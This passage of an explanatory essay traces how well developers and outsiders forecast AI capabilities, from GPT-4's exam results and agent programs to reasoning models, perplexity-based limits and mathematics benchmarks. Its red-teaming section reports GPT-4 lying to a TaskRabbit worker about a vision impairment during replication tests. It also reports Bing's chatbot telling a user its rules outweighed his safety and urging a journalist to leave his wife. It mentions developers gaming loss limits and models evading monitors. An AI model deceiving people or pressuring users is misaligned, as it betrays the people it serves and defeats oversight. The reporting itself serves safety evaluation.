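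The percentile was too high, though. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), Eric Martínez, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that a figure near 90 seemed to depend on comparing GPT-4 with people who took the exam in February. Many of those people have already failed in July, and they score lower than usual. Martínez put GPT-4 below the 69th percentile overall and at about the 48th on the essays when compared with a July group. The estimates fell to the 62nd and 42nd percentiles against people taking the exam for the first time, and to the 48th and 15th against those who passed. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but questioned how the essays had been marked. GPT-4 still passed and improved greatly on GPT-3.5, but it compared less well with lawyers than most readers had concluded from the headline.

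On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic and professional subjects, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, compared with 70.0% for GPT-3.5 and 75.2% for the best earlier system, which had been tuned for such tests. OpenAI published no prediction for this either. A month before the release, one outside forecaster used public scaling laws to predict a score of 79.4%. That implied 20.6 wrong answers per 100 questions, about 50% more than the 13.6 GPT-4 gave. GPT-4's score also left little room for improvement. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93% legitimately, and in 2025 GPT-4.1 reached only 90.2%.

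These scores may exaggerate how different the two models felt in everyday use. OpenAI showed human raters both models' answers to 5,214 prompts from real users, and the raters preferred GPT-4's answer to the older model's 70.2% of the time.

OpenAI also compared GPT-4 before and after its training on human ratings, and found that the two versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions. The model's ability to answer them came almost entirely from learning to predict text. In 2023, a base model's loss therefore gave its developer some information about nearly everything that determined its exam results, but nobody could calculate those results from the loss.

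### Bill Gates's challenge

In *The Age of AI has begun* (2023), Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates recalls challenging OpenAI in mid-2022 to build an AI that could pass the Advanced Placement biology exam without being trained specifically for it. American pupils take the exam for university credit, and Gates chose it because it asks for critical thinking as well as facts. He thought the challenge would keep OpenAI busy for two or three years.

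OpenAI returned a few months later, in September. GPT-4 answered 59 of the 60 multiple-choice questions correctly and wrote answers to six open ones. An outside expert gave it a 5, the highest possible mark.

Gates had unusually good access to OpenAI and was still wrong by years. He may have underestimated even the existing models when he set the challenge, since GPT-3.5 scored a 4 on the same exam in OpenAI's table, though the company may have tested a later version than the one that existed that summer. His account is weaker evidence of what OpenAI expected, because the company accepted the challenge while GPT-4 was still in training or about to finish, and Gates does not report whether its researchers thought they needed two years.

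### What testers found before release

More than 50 outside experts tried to find harmful behaviour in GPT-4 before its release. One group was ARC Evals, the Alignment Research Center's evaluation team, which later became the independent organisation METR. It tested whether the model could replicate autonomously, which means acquiring money and computers, copying itself onto the computers and avoiding being shut down.

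The testers gave GPT-4 a simple agent program that let it run code, reason in steps and hand work to copies of itself. They set it component tasks, such as sending a targeted phishing message, setting up a language model on a new server, hiding its traces and hiring people online. In the best-known example, the model needed a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked the model whether it was a robot. When prompted to reason aloud, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. A researcher had helped the model with some of the steps.

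ARC Evals concluded that GPT-4 was ineffective at autonomous replication. That was probably correct, but the evidence was limited. The testers could not fine-tune the model and had only early versions of it. OpenAI acknowledged that the final version had improvements relevant to the test, including handling longer texts.

Researchers at Microsoft, led by Sébastien Bubeck, also had early access and were much more impressed. For *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), they tried to avoid questions the model could have memorised. They asked for a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, code to draw a unicorn, and a way to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. GPT-4 suggested arranging the eggs in a grid on the book and laying the laptop on top. The researchers argued that the model could reasonably be seen as an early and incomplete version of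 general intelligence.

"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" also recorded strange failures. GPT-4 gave the right answer to short sums of products of single digits only 58% of the time when it had to answer immediately, though it did far better when it wrote out the steps. The researchers described their approach as somewhat subjective, and outsiders could not repeat the work exactly because they had no access to the version tested. The paper is better evidence of how surprised well-informed people were than of how general the model's intelligence was.

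Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher then at Google DeepMind, built a public game around the same unevenness, *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (2023). Players see a question, state the probability that GPT-4 will answer it correctly, and then learn whether it did. The game scores each guess in the same way as a language model's loss, which penalizes overconfidence heavily. Someone who says 90% and is wrong loses 2.3 points, while someone who says 50% loses 0.69 whether right or wrong.

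Carlini chose questions where ordinary intuition about difficulty fails. GPT-4 could write a web page that plays noughts and crosses perfectly against the user, but had trouble choosing the best move in a game itself. A person who could write that page could also choose the best move. Players of Carlini's game had the finished model's reputation and months of press coverage to draw on, so they were better placed than any developer who has to make the same guesses before training.

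### Bing's chatbot

Some members of the public had been using GPT-4 for five weeks before OpenAI announced it. On 7 February 2023, Microsoft opened a chatbot in its search engine Bing to a limited number of users, and later confirmed that the chatbot ran on a version of GPT-4.

Within days, the chatbot told one user that the year was 2022 and became hostile when corrected. It told Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich who had published its secret instructions, that its rules were more important than not harming him. In a conversation of about two hours with Kevin Roose of the New York Times, it called itself Sydney, said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

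Microsoft wrote on 15 February that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive or be provoked into an unsuitable tone. It added that it had not fully envisaged people using the product for social entertainment. The company had tested it as a search tool, using the short exchanges typical of search. On 17 February it limited conversations to five questions. There had been some warning. In November 2022 a user in India had complained on Microsoft's own forum about a rude Bing chatbot with the same name, though it is not clear which model it used.

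This was a surprise about how the model behaved. Nobody doubted that it could write a convincing love letter, but the scaling curve and the exam results gave no indication of when it would write one unasked.

### Agent programs built by outsiders

OpenAI released GPT-4 as something that answers messages. Within weeks, other people had built agent programs around it.

AutoGPT, which the game developer Toran Bruce Richards published on 30 March 2023, was the first to become famous. The user typed in a goal, and the program had GPT-4 divide it into tasks, search the web, write files, look at the results and choose what to do next. It was very popular for a while, but it often repeated the same steps or lost track of what it had already done.

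Voyager, by Guanzhi Wang and colleagues at Nvidia and several universities, appeared that May and worked much better in the narrower setting of the video game Minecraft. GPT-4 suggested the next goal, wrote a program to achieve it and revised the program after reading the game's error messages. Voyager stored working programs in a library for reuse, so the agent accumulated skills without any change to the model's weights. It collected 3.3 times as many different items as earlier agent programs, including an adapted AutoGPT. It collected far fewer when the researchers used GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4 to write the programs.

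The clearest measurement comes from SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real problems that users had reported in popular Python software. A model solves a problem if its code changes pass the same tests as the developers' fix. Carlos Jimenez and colleagues introduced the benchmark in October 2023. They gave the models each problem with some relevant files and asked for a fix in a single attempt. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved about 2%.

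In 2024 John Yang and colleagues at Princeton published SWE-agent, which gives a model commands designed for models rather than people. The model can search the code, view about 100 lines of a file at a time, edit them and run tests, and SWE-agent rejects edits that introduce syntax errors. GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, solved 12.5% of the problems with SWE-agent and 1.3% when it had to answer in a single response. On a smaller set of easier problems, it solved 18% with SWE-agent, and removing only the check on edits lowered this to 15%.

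The software around the model had thus raised its score more than ninefold without further training. This also raises doubt about ARC Evals' test, which used an early, simple agent program in 2022. When a model fails inside a weak agent program, a tester cannot easily tell whether the model or the program caused the failure. OpenAI's forecasts do not help with this, because they concerned single answers to short problems.

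### Perplexity as a yardstick in 2026

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki, who had led the pretraining of GPT-4, published the loss of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain write that the figures cover 13 models and were measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own codebase, the kind of text the company had used to check its GPT-4 forecast. Pachocki matched levels of loss with the abilities that had appeared at each level, and the Chinese journalist 杨 (2026) lists them in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*. The middle columns of the table convert each loss to perplexity and to the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gave the correct next token.

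| Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | 40% | Effective reasoning in steps |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Over 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and higher mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Solving long-open mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% | Unknown |

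The model behind the first ChatGPT and one that solves problems mathematicians had worked on for years are ten percentage points apart. Pachocki filled in the table's right-hand column after seeing what each model could do. For the last row, Pachocki expects further transformative abilities but writes "I don't know what those capabilities will be" and adds that OpenAI may not be testing for them (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

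He nevertheless proposed using loss to slow AI development. Developers would agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specified milestone. Altman and Brockman followed on 30 November with a call for agreed limits on how intelligent AI becomes, with safeguards required before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

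Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve and three objections. The most important is that loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were already an example of this, and *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports a second. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's combined index of abilities. In Kaplan's words, loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

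The history of OpenAI's models is strong evidence that pretraining loss alone is a poor measure of progress. Mowshowitz points out that Pachocki's graph shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Someone who tracked only the loss would have concluded that OpenAI was making no progress, even though it was learning to train models that reason. The 2023 finding that post-training made no difference to GPT-4's exam results was no longer a useful guide to later models.

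The second objection is that a developer could evade a limit by making the loss look worse without weakening the model. Even honest figures are hard to compare, because companies divide text into tokens differently. If a model's total loss on a phrase is 6, a company that counts four tokens in the phrase reports a loss per token of 1.5, while a company that counts six reports 1.0 and appears closer to the limit. Davidmanheim raises this problem because Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Several OpenAI employees answered that adjusting for it would not be difficult. Davidmanheim also thinks that perplexity is harder to game than most of the alternatives, though a determined developer could easily sabotage its score on a particular dataset.

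Kaplan's third objection is that if companies limit only pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to make a model's behaviour depart from what people intend. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

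Pachocki had already conceded that reasoning in steps improves results without lowering a model's perplexity, and that nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach, which is c in the formula for GPT-4. How to interpret the whole table depends on c. If c is 0.6, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed almost half of the loss that any model could remove, but if c is 0.3, it removed only about a quarter.

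A limit on perplexity could still slow progress considerably. If Ivanov's estimate for open-weight models also holds for the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the pace, because the other half of progress comes from improvements outside pretraining. Alongside loss, Kaplan would track the finished model's general ability, its skill at evading monitors and how much it speeds up AI research. These cover much more of what people fear than loss does, but a developer can measure them directly only once the model exists, whereas OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss when the training run had barely begun.

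## Reasoning drawn out of base models by reinforcement learning

OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o1 and o3 are much better at mathematics and programming. They gained most of this advantage from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. Several companies had hoped for years that such training would teach language models to reason, but its success still surprised well-informed outsiders. Researchers disagree about whether the training creates the ability or brings out one that the base model already had.

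### How the training works

OpenAI has not published its method in detail. The best public description is in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, which trained its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, into a reasoning model called R1-Zero. The prompt told the model to write out its reasoning and then its answer, but not how to reason, and DeepSeek gave it no worked solutions to imitate. Training repeated four steps:

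1. *Sampling.* The model writes 16 answers to the same question, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. *Checking.* A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the model's code against tests. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. (The model also earns a reward for keeping to the format.)
3. *Scoring against the group.* Each answer gets an advantage, A = (r − m) / s, where r is its reward, m is the group's average reward and s is the group's standard deviation.
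4. *Adjusting.* Training makes the words of answers with a positive advantage more likely and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely. A limit on each change in probability, called clipping, and a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier version of the model keep the adjustments small.

Suppose a group has four answers and only the first is correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.58. If three of the four are correct, each correct answer gets 0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. In both cases, the rarer result has the larger effect per answer.

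If all four answers are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. The base model therefore has to solve a problem occasionally before this training can help with it. With a 2% chance of success per answer, a group of four contains at least one correct answer 8% of the time, and a group of 16 does 28% of the time.

Older methods train a second network to predict the reward from an unfinished answer. DeepSeek considered this especially hard for long reasoning because the model may later retract what it first wrote. DeepSeek also avoided using a neural network to judge R1-Zero's answers, since a model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

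### From o1 to R1-Zero

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024. Its main evidence was the model's score on the AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong school pupils. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that GPT-4o solved 12% of the 2024 problems and o1 solved 74%. OpenAI also placed o1 in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions.

On 20 December OpenAI presented o3, the successor to o1. It made a large gain on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and an even more unexpected one on ARC-AGI, which François Chollet designed in 2019 to measure how well a system adapts to unfamiliar tasks. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o 5% in 2024.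 o3 scored 75.7% with six attempts at each puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. Chollet called this a "surprising and important step-function increase" and wrote that people would have to revise all their intuitions about what AI could do.

The higher score was extremely expensive. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reports that ARC Prize raised its estimate from about $3,000 a puzzle to perhaps $30,000. After another change in the assumed prices, ARC Prize now gives $4,560 a puzzle for 1,024 attempts and $26 for six, compared with about $5 for a person. OpenAI had trained this version on three quarters of the benchmark's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. The o3 that OpenAI released the following April was a different model.

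DeepSeek published R1-Zero in January 2025. In the first version of the paper, the model's score on the 2024 AIME rose during training from 15.6% to 71.0%, and reached 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers to each problem. The revised paper gives 77.9% instead of 71.0%. The model's reasoning grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands without any instruction to write more. It was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek made another model, R1, with additional training on readable examples.

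Chollet had supposed that o3 depended on reasoning examples written and labelled by people. R1-Zero showed that a model could learn to reason well without such examples during reinforcement learning, at least in mathematics and programming. But its base model had already been trained on plenty of human reasoning. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages and e-books in its training data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and that some pages contained answers generated by OpenAI's models.

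### What the developers expected

OpenAI had worked on checking models' reasoning since at least 2021, when Karl Cobbe and colleagues trained a model to judge solutions to primary-school mathematics problems. Generating many solutions and choosing the one this model rated highest improved results about as much as making the solution-writing model 30 times larger. In July 2023 Noam Brown, who had built programs that play poker and the board game Diplomacy, announced that he was joining OpenAI to generalize the methods behind them. He noted how much AlphaGo Zero gained from searching before each move, and wrote that if the work succeeded, it might one day produce language models 1,000 times better than GPT-4, though slower and more expensive to run.

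Brown wrote this 14 months before o1, and he named roughly the right mechanism. But he made the forecast conditional on success and gave no date or score. OpenAI published no numerical forecast for o1 on the AIME or for o3 on ARC-AGI, so its public record shows the direction of the change it expected, but not the size.

Other specialists also had the general idea. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* describes combining language models with AlphaGo-style reinforcement learning as a "holy grail" for many leading laboratories. ARC Prize recalls that Demis Hassabis hinted at similar research at DeepMind in June 2023. On the day OpenAI announced o1, Jason Rute wrote that its approach closely resembled methods that already worked for formal proofs. His post is in *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"*, a thread that van Doorn (2024) started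 on a forum for users of the proof-checking language Lean.

DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on a model with 30 billion parameters, and the promising results gave it the confidence to use a model of about 660 billion. It therefore had reason to expect higher scores, but some of the model's behaviour surprised it. Partway through solving an equation with nested square roots, an intermediate version of R1-Zero wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and began to re-examine its steps. DeepSeek called this an aha moment for its researchers too, and described this kind of reflection as arising spontaneously in training.

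DeepSeek later counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found they became five to seven times as common during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000.

Zichen Liu and colleagues soon replied, in *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training* (early 2025), that base models already correct themselves. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies that trace reflection to the base model, and reports long, reflective solutions among a base model's own answers to the hardest AIME problems. DeepSeek's word counts are compatible with this, since training can make an existing habit much more common, but they do not support the stronger suggestion that training created it.

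### Whether base models can already solve the problems

Yue and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, tested the same question on whole solutions. They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, using a measure called pass@k, which is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem each time, and its attempts are independent, then

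pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. Its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@256 is over 99%. If training raises its success rate to 60% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second, its pass@1 rises to 30% but its pass@256 falls to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt at a problem, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. This held in mathematics, programming and problems involving images. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the share of problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256). The researchers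 concluded that this kind of training makes a model more likely to use reasoning it already has, but does not give it new reasoning.

A model given hundreds of attempts may sometimes guess the right number, so the researchers read the base model's correct answers to AIME problems that it rarely solved. Leaving out one ambiguous case, five of the six problems had at least one solution with valid reasoning. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because code has to pass a set of tests.

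Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia replied in May 2025 with *ProRL*, short for prolonged reinforcement learning. They argued that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and used too narrow a range of tasks. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model never solved, however many attempts it made. It improved most on the kinds of task where the starting model was weakest.

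*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests that such gains arise because training on simple tasks that a model can sometimes solve lets it assemble longer chains of reasoning that the base model lacked. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly fail. If training on easier problems raises its success at each step to 95%, it solves the long problem 36% of the time. Yue and colleagues' measure would count this as a new ability, although the base model could already do each step half the time.

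The two sides therefore disagree partly about what counts as new. They also studied different training runs, most of them far smaller than those of the leading companies. The order of the training problems may matter as well. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable curriculum can take a model beyond the limits of its base model. Yue and colleagues had themselves suggested that longer training and better exploration might do the same.

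### Random rewards

In June 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues reported a result that seemed to support the view that base models already had the ability before reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that other model families improved little or got worse with random rewards, and that Qwen's gain largely vanished on the 2025 AIME.

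Shao and colleagues suspected that the cause was clipping, which limits how much each training step can raise a word's probability. If the limit is an increase of 20%, a word with a probability of 10% can rise only to 12%, but a word at 90% is unrestricted because its limit would be 108%. Clipping may therefore favour what the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to reason by writing code, which happens to work well for it.

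*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains from random rewards to contamination, the presence of test problems in the model's training data. When researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Meta's Llama 3.1. On newly generated arithmetic problems, training with correct rewards improved the Qwen model steadily, while random rewards gave unstable results. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both explanations, arguing that the effect of clipping is too small to account for the gains and that its own training problems were not contaminated. It attributes the gains to the strength of the starting model, because random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes when the model makes fewer.

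*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) tested these explanations on OLMo-2, an open model whose developers published versions from many points in its training. The problems were newly generated arithmetic, so the model could not have memorised the answers. One experiment trained two versions, one slightly further into training than the other, on the same answers and the same random rewards. When the earlier version had written the answers, the later version's score rose from 13.5% to as much as 80.0%, while the earlier version never finished above 9.5%. The quality of the answers cannot explain this difference, because both versions learned from the same ones.

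In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with meaningless tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the score of one version of the model rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, it stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The training seems to have made the model better at using its knowledge of mathematics when prompted to.

These are the best results of many runs, and the averages were much lower. In the first experiment, the later version gained only 4.5 points on average from the earlier version's answers. Across 12 late versions of the model, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. Random rewards are a poor way to train a model. But because they contain no information about which answer is correct, any improvement they produce must come from something the model had already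 learned.

### Better answers without training

If a model already has an ability, a user might be able to draw it out without changing the weights. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tried to do this by favoring complete answers to which the base model gives a high probability. They raise each answer's probability to a power and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. With a power of 4, for example, probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30% become about 61%, 19% and 19%.

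A model chooses one word at a time, and favoring likely words at each step has a different effect from favoring likely complete answers. Suppose the two 30% answers start with the same word. That word has a probability of 60%, which rises to 84% if the user raises the probabilities of the first words to the fourth power and rescales them to total 100%. The model would then usually miss the best complete answer, which starts with a different word.

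No computer can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du's program approximates the result. It writes a passage, picks a random point in it and has the model rewrite everything after that point. It compares the probabilities of the two versions to decide which to keep, and repeats this several times before extending the passage. This takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary use, though *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a variant that is 7 to 40 times faster with comparable accuracy.

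| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Karan and Du's sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Karan and Du's sampling method almost matched reinforcement learning in mathematics and beat it in programming, which the training had not covered. But the method works less well on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a small Qwen3 model on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score from 10.0% to 19.3%, while with a version of the sampling method it scored 9.8%. On the 2024 and 2025 problems, Karan and Du's original method also made the model more likely to repeat itself or never reach an answer.

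Zhang and colleagues then looked for the parts of the trained model's answers that accounted for the gain. They let the base model write but replaced its next token with the trained model's choice wherever the two models' first choices differed. Replacing about 4% of tokens in this way recovered 90.5% of the gain. The trained model always began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to start with this word recovered 35% of the gain by itself. Inserting words such as "Wait" according to fixed rules did not reproduce the rest.

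These results suggest that the base model could carry out most of the reasoning but often went wrong at a few important points. The trained model supplied the right choices at those points, so the results do not show that the base model could have made them alone. None of the 2026 work settles the dispute for the largest training runs. For small models, there is fairly strong evidence that much of the gain from ordinary reinforcement learning comes from making the base model's existing reasoning more reliable.

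### What tests before further training can miss

Predicting what a model could soon do requires estimating the effect of later training, whether it creates an ability or draws one out. Tom Davidson, Jean-Stanislas Denain and colleagues made early estimates in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023), which surveyed improvements such as better prompts, tools, agent programs and further training. To match the gains from most of these techniques, a developer would have needed more than five times as much computation in the original training, and for some, more than 20 times. The techniques usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

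R1-Zero is a newer and more dramatic example. DeepSeek puts the cost of its reinforcement learning at $202,000, assuming that each processor costs $2 an hour to rent. It had earlier put the cost of training the underlying V3 model at about $5.6 million on the same assumption. For roughly 4% of that sum, the AIME score more than quadrupled. (Neither figure includes salaries or earlier experiments.)

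A low score may not even show which model will improve more with reinforcement learning. Mao and colleagues found two versions of OLMo-2 that both scored 3.5% on a set of arithmetic problems. After the same reinforcement learning with correct rewards, the best run reached 8.5% for one version and 55% for the other.

The dispute over latent ability affects how a developer can predict the results of training. If Yue and colleagues are right, a developer can get an early estimate of what training will bring out by giving the base model many attempts at each problem. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the base model scored 10% on the AIME problems with one attempt but solved 30% of them at least once in 16. The trained model scored 19.3% with one attempt, so the base model's extra attempts correctly indicated room for improvement but overstated how much of it training would achieve. If *ProRL*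 is right, even many attempts will miss some of what longer training can add, and the developer would have to do a trial run of the training. Both approaches need a reliable way to check answers, which exists for most mathematics and programming but not for many other tasks.

Later improvements can also depend on training data that does not exist when the developer tests the model. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Math-7B in September 2024. Four months later DeepSeek fine-tuned it on about 800,000 examples that did not exist when Alibaba released the model, most of them reasoning produced with DeepSeek's own new models. The fine-tuned model scored 55.5% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. Yue and colleagues found that it solved more problems than the base model at every number of attempts they tried, so repeatedly sampling the base model would not have revealed its full potential.

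## Hard mathematics

By the end of 2024, OpenAI's best reasoning models could solve most of the problems in a school contest like the AIME, so researchers needed harder questions to tell models apart. Within two years, AI was settling questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for generations. Most outsiders had expected this to take decades. Some people inside the companies expected it sooner, but several of them still thought it would take much longer than it did.

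### Two scores for o3

In November 2024 the research institute Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems written by more than 60 mathematicians, each with a definite answer that a program can check. The best models of the time solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25.2%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. But Crouse (2025) reports in *OpenAI's o3* that the version OpenAI released to the public the following spring scored only about 10% when Epoch tested it.

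OpenAI's score of over 25% for o3 and the lower score Epoch later found were probably both correct. Dataconomy quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, as saying that o3 passed 25% in "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that OpenAI let the model do far more computation than usual on each question. OpenAI's published results had also included a lower score, which matched Epoch's. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* reports that every released version of o3 used less computation than the one ARC Prize had tested before release. OpenAI's Wenda Zhou said the company had optimised the public model for speed and everyday use.

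OpenAI used 180 problems and Epoch used 290, but luck in the selection cannot explain the gap. A model with a 10% chance of solving each problem would solve 45 or more out of 180 less than once in a million tries. Unless the 180 problems were much easier than the rest, the difference came from the model and the computation. In effect, OpenAI's spending on computation showed early what cheaper models would do later. By the end of 2025, the best score on FrontierMath was 40%.

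OpenAI had also paid for the test. Epoch AI explains in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them and could see the solutions. Epoch was still preparing a set of 50 whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the arrangement and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about the arrangement.

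A developer with access to the solutions could train a model on them, even by accident. The lower scores with less computation are mild evidence that this did not happen, since a model that had memorised the answers could repeat them with little computation.

OpenAI commissioned these problems when existing models could solve hardly any of them, and it then commissioned a harder set. Both purchases suggest that it expected later models to do better, but they don't show how high it thought o3 would score.

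Even FrontierMath's creators were surprised by how quickly models improved on it, according to the forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. Its author argues that some problems turned out to be unexpectedly simple for AI. If a later model raised the score from 30% to 60%, readers who could not see the problems would not know whether it had begun to reason like a researcher or had improved by only about one school year.

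### A gold medal at the Olympiad

Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, have four and a half hours on each of two days to solve three problems, each worth seven points. They have to write full proofs, so a computer cannot mark their work by comparing a final number with the right one.

In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, under the same time limits as human contestants and without tools. It scored 35 of 42 points, exactly the threshold for a gold medal. OpenAI hired former medallists to mark the work, and three of them agreed that each proof was correct. Google DeepMind's model also scored 35, and the contest's own graders marked its proofs. A year earlier, DeepMind's more specialised system had scored 28.

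In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Alex Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown describe preparing OpenAI's attempt at the International Mathematical Olympiad in about two months. They built on many colleagues' work and on ideas that had begun to come together about six months earlier. They improved the reinforcement learning of a general model on tasks whose results are hard to check, and ran it for hours on several lines of reasoning at once. The model was not built specifically for the Olympiad.

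The AI researcher Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky had publicly disagreed about this event years earlier. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records the estimates they made in November 2021. The table compares these with the odds on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* and with an OpenAI researcher's view as Brown remembers it.

| Forecaster | Date | Event | Chance |
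|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | November 2021 | Gold for any AI, 2022–2025 | 8% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | November 2021 | An AI capable of gold by the end of 2025 | At least 16% |
| Market traders | 12 July 2025 | Gold for any AI by the end of 2025 | 45% |
| A researcher at OpenAI | About May 2025 | Gold for OpenAI's model in 2025 | Under 33% |

Christiano proposed a way to score his disagreement with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had given an AI a 16% chance of winning a gold medal, and Christiano had given it 8%, so a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky log₂(16/8) = 1 bit of credit. If no AI won gold, Christiano would earn only log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit, because both had thought gold unlikely. Christiano also wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%.

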